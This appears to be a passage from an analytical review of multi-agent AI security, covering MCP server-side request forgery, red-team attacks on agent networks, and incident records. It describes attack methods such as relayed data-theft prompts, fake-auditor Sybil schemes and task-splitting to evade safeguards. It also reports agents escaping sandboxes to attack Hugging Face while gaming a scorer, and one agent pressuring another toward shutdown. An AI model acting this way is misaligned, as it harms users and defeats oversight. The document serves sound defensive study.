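The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most informative because both run the same agent. Without making the model more sceptical, NemoClaw's container and filter stopped attackers from overwriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, listing its environment variables, stealing stored credentials and fetching arbitrary web pages.

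Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its attention to security and its smaller set of features. The smaller feature set may explain more of the result than the attention to security. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and seven of the remaining 12 succeeded, while seven of 15 succeeded against Nanobot. OpenClaw's security audit was supposed to catch dangerous code in skills, but it recognised a call to the function "eval" only if the parentheses were on the same line.

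Two attacks worked on all four agents. One let a user extract another user's conversations, and the other got the agent to message people it had no reason to contact. The second attack matters for multi-agent systems because an agent that will message anyone can pass an attack to other agents.

The agents ran on an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, some after changes to the prompt, but the attempt to extract the other user's conversations from GPT-5.5 failed within the token budget. The study counted an attack as successful if it worked in one of three trials, which shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The study is good evidence that agents are easy to attack, but it does not show whether they are easier to attack than messages, because it tested no attacks on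 messages between agents.

### The same flaw in five organisations' MCP servers

In the first step of the OpenClaw gateway attack, the attacker chooses the address that the software connects to. This is server-side request forgery, in which someone gets a server to make a request that they could not make themselves. For example, if a company's website previews any link that a visitor pastes in, a visitor could paste the address of the company's internal payroll page. The visitor's computer can't reach that page, but the web server is inside the company's network, so it fetches the page and shows the visitor a preview. On rented cloud computers, attackers often target an internal address that provides access credentials.

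A server that blocks a list of forbidden addresses can still be made to connect to one. In DNS rebinding, a domain name points to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the server connects. A permitted page can also redirect the server to a forbidden address. The server therefore has to check the IP address at the moment it connects, and again after every redirect.

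An MCP server with this flaw fetches a link or path from an agent without checking it first. Anyone who can steer the agent, for example with a hidden instruction in a document, can then choose what the server connects to. In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed flaws of this type after he reported them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia.

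The public record confirms the Google case. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the official entry for the flaw, dates from 31 July. The affected software, MCP Toolbox for Databases, connects agents to databases. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the software sanitized user input but did not safely limit redirects or check the IP address it was about to contact. The flaw has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. Stanciuc reports that Google's fix adds protection against DNS rebinding and lists of permitted and blocked addresses, and that Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin.

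The evidence for the other four fixes is Mohiuddin's own account. He writes that JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation, one that checked the web domain against a list and one that fetched any link it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched a caller's link. He says the bank's security team confirmed the finding, which he rates as medium severity, and deployed a fix. Weaviate restricted the addresses in one module to Google's services. He also says that five US federal government MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

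### Broken trust or unchecked addresses

Mohiuddin thinks these flaws are structural. In May 2026 he predicted that if he was right, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. In June he set out the wider theory in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. The draft appeared under the surname Syed, and the body has not endorsed it.

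Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes an attack pattern called Protocol Pivoting. An agent reads a hostile instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to another agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and negotiates with an outside company in the first agent's name. The attack crosses three protocols, so a defence that covers only one would miss the movement between them. On this reading, the underlying fault is that agents and servers trust one another too easily.

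The evidence favours the simpler reading, that the servers failed to validate addresses. Google's record classifies the flaw as ordinary server-side request forgery. The fixes at Google and Weaviate restrict where the server may connect, and JPMorgan's two tools differed in this respect. None of these details involves one agent trusting another. The draft presents Protocol Pivoting as a matter for further analysis and reports no case of an attacker completing all the steps. Its scanner for MCP flaws had found server-side request forgery only on test servers built to contain it.

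Mohiuddin's prediction does not help decide between the two readings. Unconnected teams would make the same mistake if MCP encouraged it, but web developers also made it independently long before MCP existed. *Otto Support*, a guide to such flaws from the security firm Bishop Fox, calls them old web vulnerabilities in new packaging. Better evidence for the trust reading would be an attack that succeeded even though every server checked its addresses correctly.

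The trust reading helps explain why the mistake is common and serious. Syed points out that a server's developers tend to assume a tool call comes from an authorised application that has vetted its inputs, when a model may have copied the link from a stranger's web page. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, the summary of a conference talk, adds that familiar flaws do more damage in MCP servers, which often run with production credentials and wide network access. But this trust is between an agent and a tool, and the remedy is to repair the tool, so it supports the agent view more than the message view.

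Who should make that repair is also disputed. When the security company OX Security reported another weakness, in which an agent could add a dangerous command to a local MCP configuration file, Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft replied that the behaviour was intended. LangChain holds each application's developers responsible for checking inputs, according to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 version of MCP moves still more of the enforcement from the protocol to individual developers, which would make the security of each agent's tools depend even more on who wrote them.

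### What the receiver can know

Critics of the agent view reply that even if harm depends on whether the receiving agent obeys a request, the agent can't judge the request well without knowing who originated it. The only OpenClaw advisory on communication between agents supports their argument.

OpenClaw can send a prompt from one agent's session to another's. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored the incoming prompt as a user's turn, without marking that it came from another agent. The receiving model treated it as an instruction from its user. An attacker who had influenced one agent, perhaps through a hostile web page, could therefore use that agent to send fake user instructions to every agent it could contact.

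OpenClaw's developers solved this by recording whether each prompt came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. A more sceptical model would not have solved it, because the conversation did not show where prompts came from. The software now puts a short note before prompts from other sessions and leaves those prompts out of the agent's long-term memory, so that the agent can't later mistake them for the user's words. Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling all text that enters the context window with its source, and making permission to use a tool depend on that label.

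The label in OpenClaw shows that another agent sent a prompt, but not that the prompt's content came from a stranger's email, information the orchestrator in the Harlow example would need. Experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Lee and Tiwari suggest that a model may also ignore the label.

Someone who holds the agent view can reply, as Pirch and colleagues argue, that the model should not make the decision. Strict limits in the surrounding software work well for requests that are wrong no matter who makes them. For example, an MCP server can refuse to fetch the cloud computer's credentials without knowing who asked. A request to change Harlow's bank account is harder, because it is legitimate only if it comes from Harlow. The company can forbid the payments agent to accept new account numbers in messages, but suppliers do change banks, and whoever updates the supplier file will still have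 to check who is asking.

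## The view that the weakness lies in how agents are combined

Suppose the company in the Harlow example limits its payments agent to the accounts in the supplier file, and lets the mail agent update that file when a supplier writes in with new details. A tester who examined each agent separately would find little to worry about, because the mail agent can't move money and the payments agent ignores account numbers in messages. Yet anyone who can write a convincing email can now redirect the €18,400. The company created this weakness by letting one agent change the file that the other relies on, so an attacker doesn't need to alter a message or take over an agent.

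Some researchers think the main problem is how agents are combined. They argue that safe parts don't guarantee a safe system, so agents that pass every test individually can still fail when they work together.

The idea is older than AI agents. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces it to software engineering, where researchers have studied since the 1990s how components that work separately can clash when combined. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a formal proof for AI agents but concedes that security researchers have known the underlying problem for decades, from cases where several harmless permissions combine into a dangerous one.

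Language-model agents make such clashes harder to predict, because they decide during a task whom to contact and what to ask. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore advises companies to test for failures that emerge from interaction even when every agent has passed its own evaluation. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these failures often take time to develop, so testers have to run the whole system for many rounds.

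### Four attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how researchers looked for such failures by attacking a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of human users. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, and a timer woke each one every few minutes so it could act without waiting for its user. They could post in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay each other and trade goods. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of conversation history and had built relationships and reputations.

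The platform had some basic protections. Agents voted each other's contributions up or down, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. The platform also imposed a 30-minute delay between posts and limited how often agents could use their tools.

The simplest attack was a single message presented as a relay game. It asked the receiving agent to look up its user's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it went on circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls at the expense of the victims' users. Lee and Tiwari had already shown that a carefully built prompt can copy itself from agent to agent. The relay game did not need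 such careful design, because the platform gave every agent a directory, a messaging tool and access to private data.

In the second attack, the attacker manipulated a reputable agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few more agents to upvote and comment on the post. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that started it wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and nothing in the thread linked it to the attacker. The user whose agent made the accusation had neither written nor approved it.

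The third attack exploited agents' caution. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, as anyone on the platform could. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. A victim that checked the story with those colleagues was therefore asking the attacker. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as several independent ones.

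Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, which suggested that they were not independent auditors. It still replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and number of messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every task. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs had no record of this.

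The fourth attack used one agent as a go-between for reaching another. A user had trusted an agent with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. Without contacting that agent directly, the attacker told a second agent that it was the first one's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about its setup and report back. The second agent wrote its own friendly request rather than forwarding the attacker's message, expanded it into a questionnaire, and asked what the first agent's user hoped to achieve and whether anything was causing difficulty. Over five messages, it obtained all four pieces of information and passed them to the attacker.

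In the Harlow example, a relayed instruction carries the attacker's account number to the payments agent. Here the attacker's words disappeared after the first step, so a filter that searched the go-between's messages for the original text would have found nothing. A reader of those messages would have seen one agent trying to help another.

| Attack | Point of entry | Spread | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
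| Relay game | A direct message to one agent | Each agent forwards the instructions to another agent of its choice | Every agent that takes part discloses its user's wallet data |
| False accusation | The attacker's prompting of a few agents | Forum posts, comments and votes | The agents that make, repeat and embellish the accusation |
| Fake auditors | Direct messages from three accounts the attacker registered | The victim's own checks, which lead back to the attacker | The victim, which discloses private conversations or changes its own instructions |
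| Go-between | A direct message to one agent | A new request that the go-between writes itself | The second agent, which discloses the data, and the go-between, which delivers it |

The attacker altered no messages in any of these cases, and in three of them controlled none of the agents that spread the attack or did the harm. The fake auditors are a less clear-cut example, because the attacker controlled three agents from the start. The victim that added the attacker's text to its system prompt also became a taken-over agent, since the attacker then controlled part of its instructions.

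### Resistance spread in the same way

Some agents refused to cooperate with the fake auditors. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the attack "social engineering by consensus". These agents were on the same platform as the agents that complied and received the same kind of messages.

A few agents also began to warn others without being told to. One regularly posted that suspicious content was increasing, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its user's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted its norms before encountering any attack.

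The forum and its votes had therefore spread both a false accusation and a useful warning. This supports the view that the arrangement of a network matters, because the same agents became safer or less safe depending on what the others were posting. But a builder can't count on a forum to make agents safer, since the others voted down the agent that rightly objected to the witch hunt.

Microsoft Research gives case studies and almost no success rates. The relay game reached all six agents, but that was one message in one small group. Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents complied with the fake auditors and "a subset" resisted, but gives no totals for either. It also doesn't measure how much the manifesto reduced the success of later attacks, or say which attacks worked on which models. The failures may therefore have been concentrated among agents running on GPT-4o, the oldest of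 the models.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

A few months earlier, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had run a smaller and looser test, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents built with OpenClaw. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and a long-term memory, and it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. A separate survey with the same main title, which covers attacks on AI agents, appeared in November 2026.

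In most of the study's eleven main cases, a person misled a single agent. A few depend on contact between agents, and the clearest of these needed almost no deception. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and Flux set up a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

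Each agent was following a harmless instruction, and either one alone would have stopped for lack of a partner, so this is a very clear example of a combined failure. But the damage was slight, because the conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, which costs very little to generate.

An earlier attempt to start such a loop failed when Flux mistook its own posts in a shared chat room for those of a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues argue that this kind of failure has no equivalent for an agent working alone. *Worse Together* (2026) studied teams in which every user has a separate agent and found that this arrangement can itself create coordination problems that matter for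 safety, even without an attacker.

The most serious multi-agent case began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check the constitution, it sent Flux a manipulative email to try to make it do so. Ash also removed several people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Without being told to, it sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the constitution was for.

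Shapira and colleagues treat the last step as evidence that contact between agents extends an attacker's reach. That is fair, although they don't report that Jarvis or Flux obeyed. The case supports the agent view at least as well. Once Ash accepted rules from a document that a stranger could edit, the stranger controlled part of its instructions, and Ash caused all the harm that followed.

In two cases, the agents Doug and Mira check each other. In the first, a researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it. However, they confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They then took each other's agreement as further support.

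The victims of Microsoft's fake auditors made a similar mistake, with a worse outcome. In both cases, the agreement between several voices added no information because it all came from one source. A company that adds a second agent to check the first may gain less than it expects if both rely on the same account, file or message.

In the other case, a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When both posted summaries of their day, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their file systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. One agent's caution spread to another, as with the privacy manifesto. Doug had also taught Mira how to download research papers, and Shapira and colleagues point out that agents can pass on bad habits the same way they pass on useful skills.

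The researchers designed the study to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They also tried many attacks that they did not document, so we can't judge from the published cases how typical the failures were.

### A gullible agent in every case

The obvious objection is that each of these attacks needed at least one agent to make a foolish mistake, and that the network only gave more agents the chance to make one. The relay game would have ended with the first agent that refused to send its user's wallet data to a stranger. The fake auditors got nothing from agents that didn't accept agreement as proof. In the go-between attack, the second agent disclosed medical information to an agent it had no reason to trust with it.

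One of the failed attacks in the study by Shapira and colleagues supports the objection. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. As in the relay game, the attack was meant to pass from agent to agent. The update contained encoded instructions for every agent that read it to send its identifiers to an outside email address and spread a false warning that data would soon be wiped. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attack and refused to post it, so nothing spread.

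Testing a single agent could reproduce at least part of some of Microsoft Research's attacks, although Microsoft Research writes that none can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. Yang and colleagues propose removing the interaction between agents. A tester could do this by sending the relay message to one agent, with a dummy directory, and checking whether it disclosed the wallet data and tried to forward the instructions. The test would miss the twelve minutes of circulation and the cost of the model calls, but it would reveal the theft of data. A tester could also send one agent the friendly questionnaire. The pile-on is much harder to reproduce because it depended on dozens of agents reacting to each other's comments and votes.

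An agent that passed demanding tests and still failed in a network might help answer the objection, since it couldn't easily be called gullible. Microsoft researchers Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) make a comparison of this kind in a follow-up article, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. They write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been nearly immune to prompt injections in their earlier simulated marketplace, whereas even GPT-5 struggled on the platform with over 100 agents. But the two results involve different models and different attacks, so they don't show that the network made the difference.

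The article's main experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Huang and colleagues had one agent sell coffee beans to another. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between would benefit both. When GPT-5.1 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special instructions, every outcome left both sides better off.

The researchers then gave the buyer strange bargaining tactics, which a model had generated from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. In one, inspired by an article on neural networks, the buyer claimed that its payment software was mathematically unable to offer more than $3 a bean. Faced with tactics like these, GPT-5.1 sometimes sold at a loss. The seller was not part of a network of agents, and it had behaved sensibly until it met an unfamiliar kind of argument. Some of the failures on Microsoft's platform may have had the same cause, in which case better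 tests of individual agents would have found them.

### What no single agent could see

Defenders of the combination view reply that even a sceptical agent can only judge what it sees. Microsoft Research makes this point about the go-between attack. The go-between saw a request to help a newcomer, and the second agent saw an offer of help from an established member of the platform. Only someone who traced the messages from the attacker through the go-between to the second agent and back could have recognised the theft.

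Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make this reply more exact as part of a formal argument about agent safety. They consider a dangerous program split into two harmless pieces. If one agent runs both pieces, a monitor that reads everything the agent reads has all the information it needs, although working out what the pieces do together may be difficult. If two agents with separate monitors run one piece each, each monitor reads only a harmless piece and lets it through, even if it could recognise the complete program perfectly. A monitor with access to both agents would solve that problem, but agents often belong to different companies that use separate safety controls.

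How well the reply works depends on the attack. It fails for the relay game, because every agent received the full instructions, including the demand for private data. It works better for the fake auditor attack, since the victim couldn't see that one person had registered all three accounts, although it could still have kept its conversations private. In the false accusation, the later commenters couldn't see that an attacker had started the thread, but the agents that invented evidence were at fault no matter who started it.

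The go-between attack is the best evidence for the combination view, because nothing the first agent did looked wrong from its position until private data started to arrive. A rule that the second agent never discuss its user's health with other agents would have stopped the theft, but an assistant that arranges medical appointments may need to share some of this information with a clinic's agent. To tell a clinic's request from an attacker's, the second agent would need to know who was really asking, and the go-between had removed that information when it rewrote the request.

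Similarly, how careful the mail agent needs to be when it updates Harlow's account number depends on what the payments agent does with the file. A tester could fault the mail agent for accepting the email, but the same behaviour would be acceptable if the file held only addresses for Christmas cards. The tester therefore has to look at both agents together to decide whether either one is safe enough.

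Microsoft Research recommends changing both the agents and how they are combined. It wants developers to train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and to doubt claims that many agents repeat, which concedes part of the objection about gullible agents. It also recommends limiting how far a message can travel, checking that apparently independent accounts really are independent, and recording which agents communicated with whom, none of which an individual agent could do alone. Neither study shows whether the agents or their connections matter more, because neither kept the agents the same while changing only how they were connected. Some later experiments do this.

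## What incident records show

Researchers collect incident reports to learn what attackers have actually done to groups of agents, since experiments show only what is possible. These reports contain very few attacks that clearly spread through messages between agents. However, such attacks are hard to find in the reports, because the people who compile them usually record how an incident began and what damage it did, but not the steps in between.

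### How ROGUE-AI selects and labels incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents that collects incident reports and rebuilds many of the incidents as experiments. An event qualifies if an agent's tool use caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and if it was first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Its catalogue covers harm to real users, attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, campaigns from threat reports, and failures during AI companies' own evaluations. It leaves out research prototypes, and therefore laboratory experiments such as Agent-in-the-Middle.

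The system found 253 incidents and compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem. Some headlines were unreliable. One attributed the deletion of a Swedish television show's finished season to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error. The system confirmed 244 incidents, 76 of them only after a correction.

Of these, 199 met the remaining conditions. The harm had to result from an action the agent chose, and researchers had to be able to reproduce the incident without training a model. Wang and colleagues also excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted.

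Two language models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. The labels include the setting the agent worked in, the type of attacker (if there was one) and a single root cause. When a report gave several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision. For example, if an agent obeyed text on a web page, they chose "untrusted instruction", the root cause behind prompt injection.

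### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

Untrusted instructions are the most common root cause, causing 82 of the 199 incidents. Nearly all of those 82 are attacks that researchers demonstrated, and the incidents that harmed real users look very different.

| Type of incident | Incidents | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' demonstration on a shipped product | 89 | 88 | 76 |
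| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 2 |

The other 38 incidents come from companies' evaluations and from threat reports.

Of the 72 cases of harm in the wild, 62 involved no attack. In July 2025, for instance, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, but the agent had the credentials for the live database and a task that seemed to require a change. The most common causes of harm in the wild were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient (23 incidents), and taking a drastic step without the confirmation a human process would have required (21). Most recorded harm is therefore not evidence about whether attacks come through messages or through agents.

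Prompt injection worked in 76 of the researchers' demonstrations on shipped products, so the low number of real cases doesn't show that the attack fails. Attackers may have easier options. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, write that there are many papers on AI security but few documented operational incidents, because attackers prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers. The studies they cite for this preference date from 2023 and 2024, before companies used agents widely, so the preference may be weaker now.

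Wang and colleagues also tested whether current models would repeat the recorded mistakes. They built 108 simulations of 96 incidents and ran five models in them. Most of the simulations had a matching control that lacked only the suspected cause. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of the incident sessions and in at most 1 percent of the control sessions.

The most successful attacks used a malicious or altered component, such as a skill or an MCP server. They caused harm in 49 to 73 percent of sessions, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 28 percent for attacks that used untrusted instructions. The user asks for the component, and the agent follows its setup steps as the attacker intended. This supports the view that an agent's own tools are a weak point. But some components do harm as soon as an agent calls them, so the high rates partly reflect the component rather than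 the agent's judgement.

### Eight incidents in multi-agent settings

Only 8 of the 199 incidents (4 percent) are recorded as having a multi-agent setting. Three stem from untrusted instructions, three from agents that went beyond their assigned scope, one from unchecked authority and one from disregard of a user's rule.

Each incident has only one setting, which describes where the agent worked. Claude Code can delegate work to sub-agents, but an incident involving it could be counted only as a coding incident. An agent in a multi-agent system can also cause harm without receiving a message from another agent. No label records how an attack spread, so the catalogue doesn't show how many incidents involved messages between agents.

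The labels also have no obvious place for message tampering. They allow the attacker to be the writer of some content, the supplier of a component, someone in conversation with the agent, or the agent's owner. Someone who intercepts a message between two agents is none of these.

At least one case in the catalogue does appear to involve a relayed instruction. A trader tweeted an instruction in Morse code, the chatbot Grok relayed it, and another agent sent cryptocurrency from a wallet. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case, none of the five current models repeated the mistake, but the older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B did.

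Other multi-agent failures were easier to reproduce. The results supported the reported cause in seven of the nine multi-agent simulations, while 11 of the 12 simulations of prompt injection on enterprise and assistant agents produced no harm in the main tests. In one multi-agent workspace, GPT-5.6-luna sent out account balances in 20 of 30 repeated sessions and in none of the 60 control sessions. Nine simulations are too few to rank the risks, but they suggest that progress against hostile documents has not solved the problems that arise when agents act for one another.

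### Published attacks are a separate count

*Agents of Chaos*, a November 2026 survey, identifies 284 distinct attacks described by researchers in 98 sources up to July 2026. It shares its main title with the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues. The survey assigns each attack one main class, based on the mechanism that decides whether the attack works.

| Main mechanism | Attacks | Share (%) |
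|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | 24.6 |
| Prompt injection | 57 | 20.1 |
| Skills and other supply-chain components | 51 | 18.0 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 34 | 12.0 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8.5 |
| Backdoors that a trigger activates | 19 | 6.7 |
| Interaction between agents | 18 | 6.3 |
| Goals, tasks and planning | 11 | 3.9 |

The survey classes an attack as multi-agent only if interaction between agents is central to it. All 18 attacks in that class spread from agent to agent, but this follows from the definition and isn't a finding about attackers. Across the whole survey, 16 attacks enter through a message between agents and then spread from agent to agent.

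The survey's researchers warn that their numbers reflect the literature, not how common or serious the attacks are in practice. The numbers also depend on what counts as one attack. If an instruction works the same way in a web page, an email and a tool's output, the survey may count it once. Before the two coders reconciled their lists, one had recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 appeared on both. They agreed on the main class for 79 percent of the shared entries that both had classified.

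The 6.3 percent therefore means that researchers have published relatively few attacks that work mainly through interaction between agents. It doesn't measure the share of real attacks that use messages. We also can't compare it directly with the 4 percent in ROGUE-AI, because that figure counts incidents by their setting, not their mechanism, and includes incidents without an attacker.

### The message board that OpenAI's agents built

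Two well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 did involve many agents working together. Neither involved an outsider who corrupted the agents' messages.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. Instead, many of them worked together, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. The evaluation nonprofit METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning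 and collaboration* (2026).

The sandboxes shared only an internal service from which agents could install software packages. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task used this service to leave a note asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to create this message board, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service.

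In early July, when OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service after an outage, they cleared the board, apparently without realising its importance. On 8 July agents created a new board by writing messages in the names of folders. METR found that over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In both explanations, the incident began with the agents'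 own efforts to pass a test, without a human directing them.

Messages nevertheless influenced what the agents did. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. METR also found that one agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

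The "GO" message was genuine, and a digital signature would only have confirmed that another agent had sent it. No attacker had taken over the sending agent, but it lacked the authority to approve the action. The connection was unusual because OpenAI had never meant these agents to communicate.

The case gives each of the three views some support. A message removed one agent's hesitation, which shows how much influence text from another agent can have. But William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that did may have welcomed an excuse to continue. Some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, so reading the messages was not enough to make every agent join.

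The incident records most strongly support the view that the arrangement of agents matters. METR writes that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The shared package service made this possible by connecting agents that OpenAI had tried to separate. The case resembles the forum on Microsoft's test platform, except that here no attacker started the discussion.

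Wang and colleagues tested the first step more directly by running 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key, the first after 62 seconds, and all 35 read other agents' posts. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some data instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

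In another run, the researchers forbade the agents to message each other, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. The prompt in that run also contained a sentence about scoring, absent from reports of the real incident, that may have increased the pressure to finish. The experiment reproduces only the start of the incident. No agent holding another agent's key ever opened the board, so the requests went unanswered, and Wang and colleagues did not try to recreate the attack that followed.

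Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. One instance also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted software supply-chain attack. As in OpenAI's case, the agents communicated by a route their testers had not intended, and Anderson does not mention an outside attacker.

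### The espionage campaign that divided its work

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and published its account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods, describes the group as probably linked to China. The group used agents running in Claude Code, with tools connected through MCP, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agents searched for weaknesses, collected credentials and extracted data. Some of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

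The group got around Claude's safeguards partly by dividing the work. MITRE writes that human operators broke the attacks into separate tasks and used invented personas to make the requests seem acceptable. In Anderson's version, Claude itself split the work into harmless-looking parts, which other Claude agents then carried out. In both accounts, an agent could work on its part without seeing a request for the whole attack.

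A safeguard that checks one agent at a time has the same difficulty here as with Franco and Gershenson's split program. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that individually safe agents can still do unsafe things together.

The GTG-1002 campaign is much weaker evidence about how outsiders attack a company's own agents. The group ran the system from the start, so it did not need to intercept messages or get a hostile instruction past an uncompromised orchestrator. The agents' messages served their operators' purpose, and the victims were organisations outside the system. Because the attackers controlled all the agents' instructions, one could call every agent taken over, but nobody had taken them from a legitimate user.

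The difference matters for defence. If the company in the Harlow example signed every message between its agents, a spy could still run a separate group of agents elsewhere just as easily. Anthropic and other model providers are better placed to act because they can look for connections between tasks that seem harmless on their own. ROGUE-AI's selection rules would exclude the campaign because they leave out agents that do what a malicious owner wants. A catalogue with different rules could count it as a major multi-agent attack.

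### What the counts leave out

The number of incidents depends on how many systems there are to attack. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI, but they are also among the most widely used agents. Far fewer companies have let groups of agents exchange messages between organisations, where interception would be most practical. A small number of incidents could mean that these systems are safe or only that they are rare. The catalogue doesn't include how many such systems are running and for how long, which researchers would need to calculate a rate.

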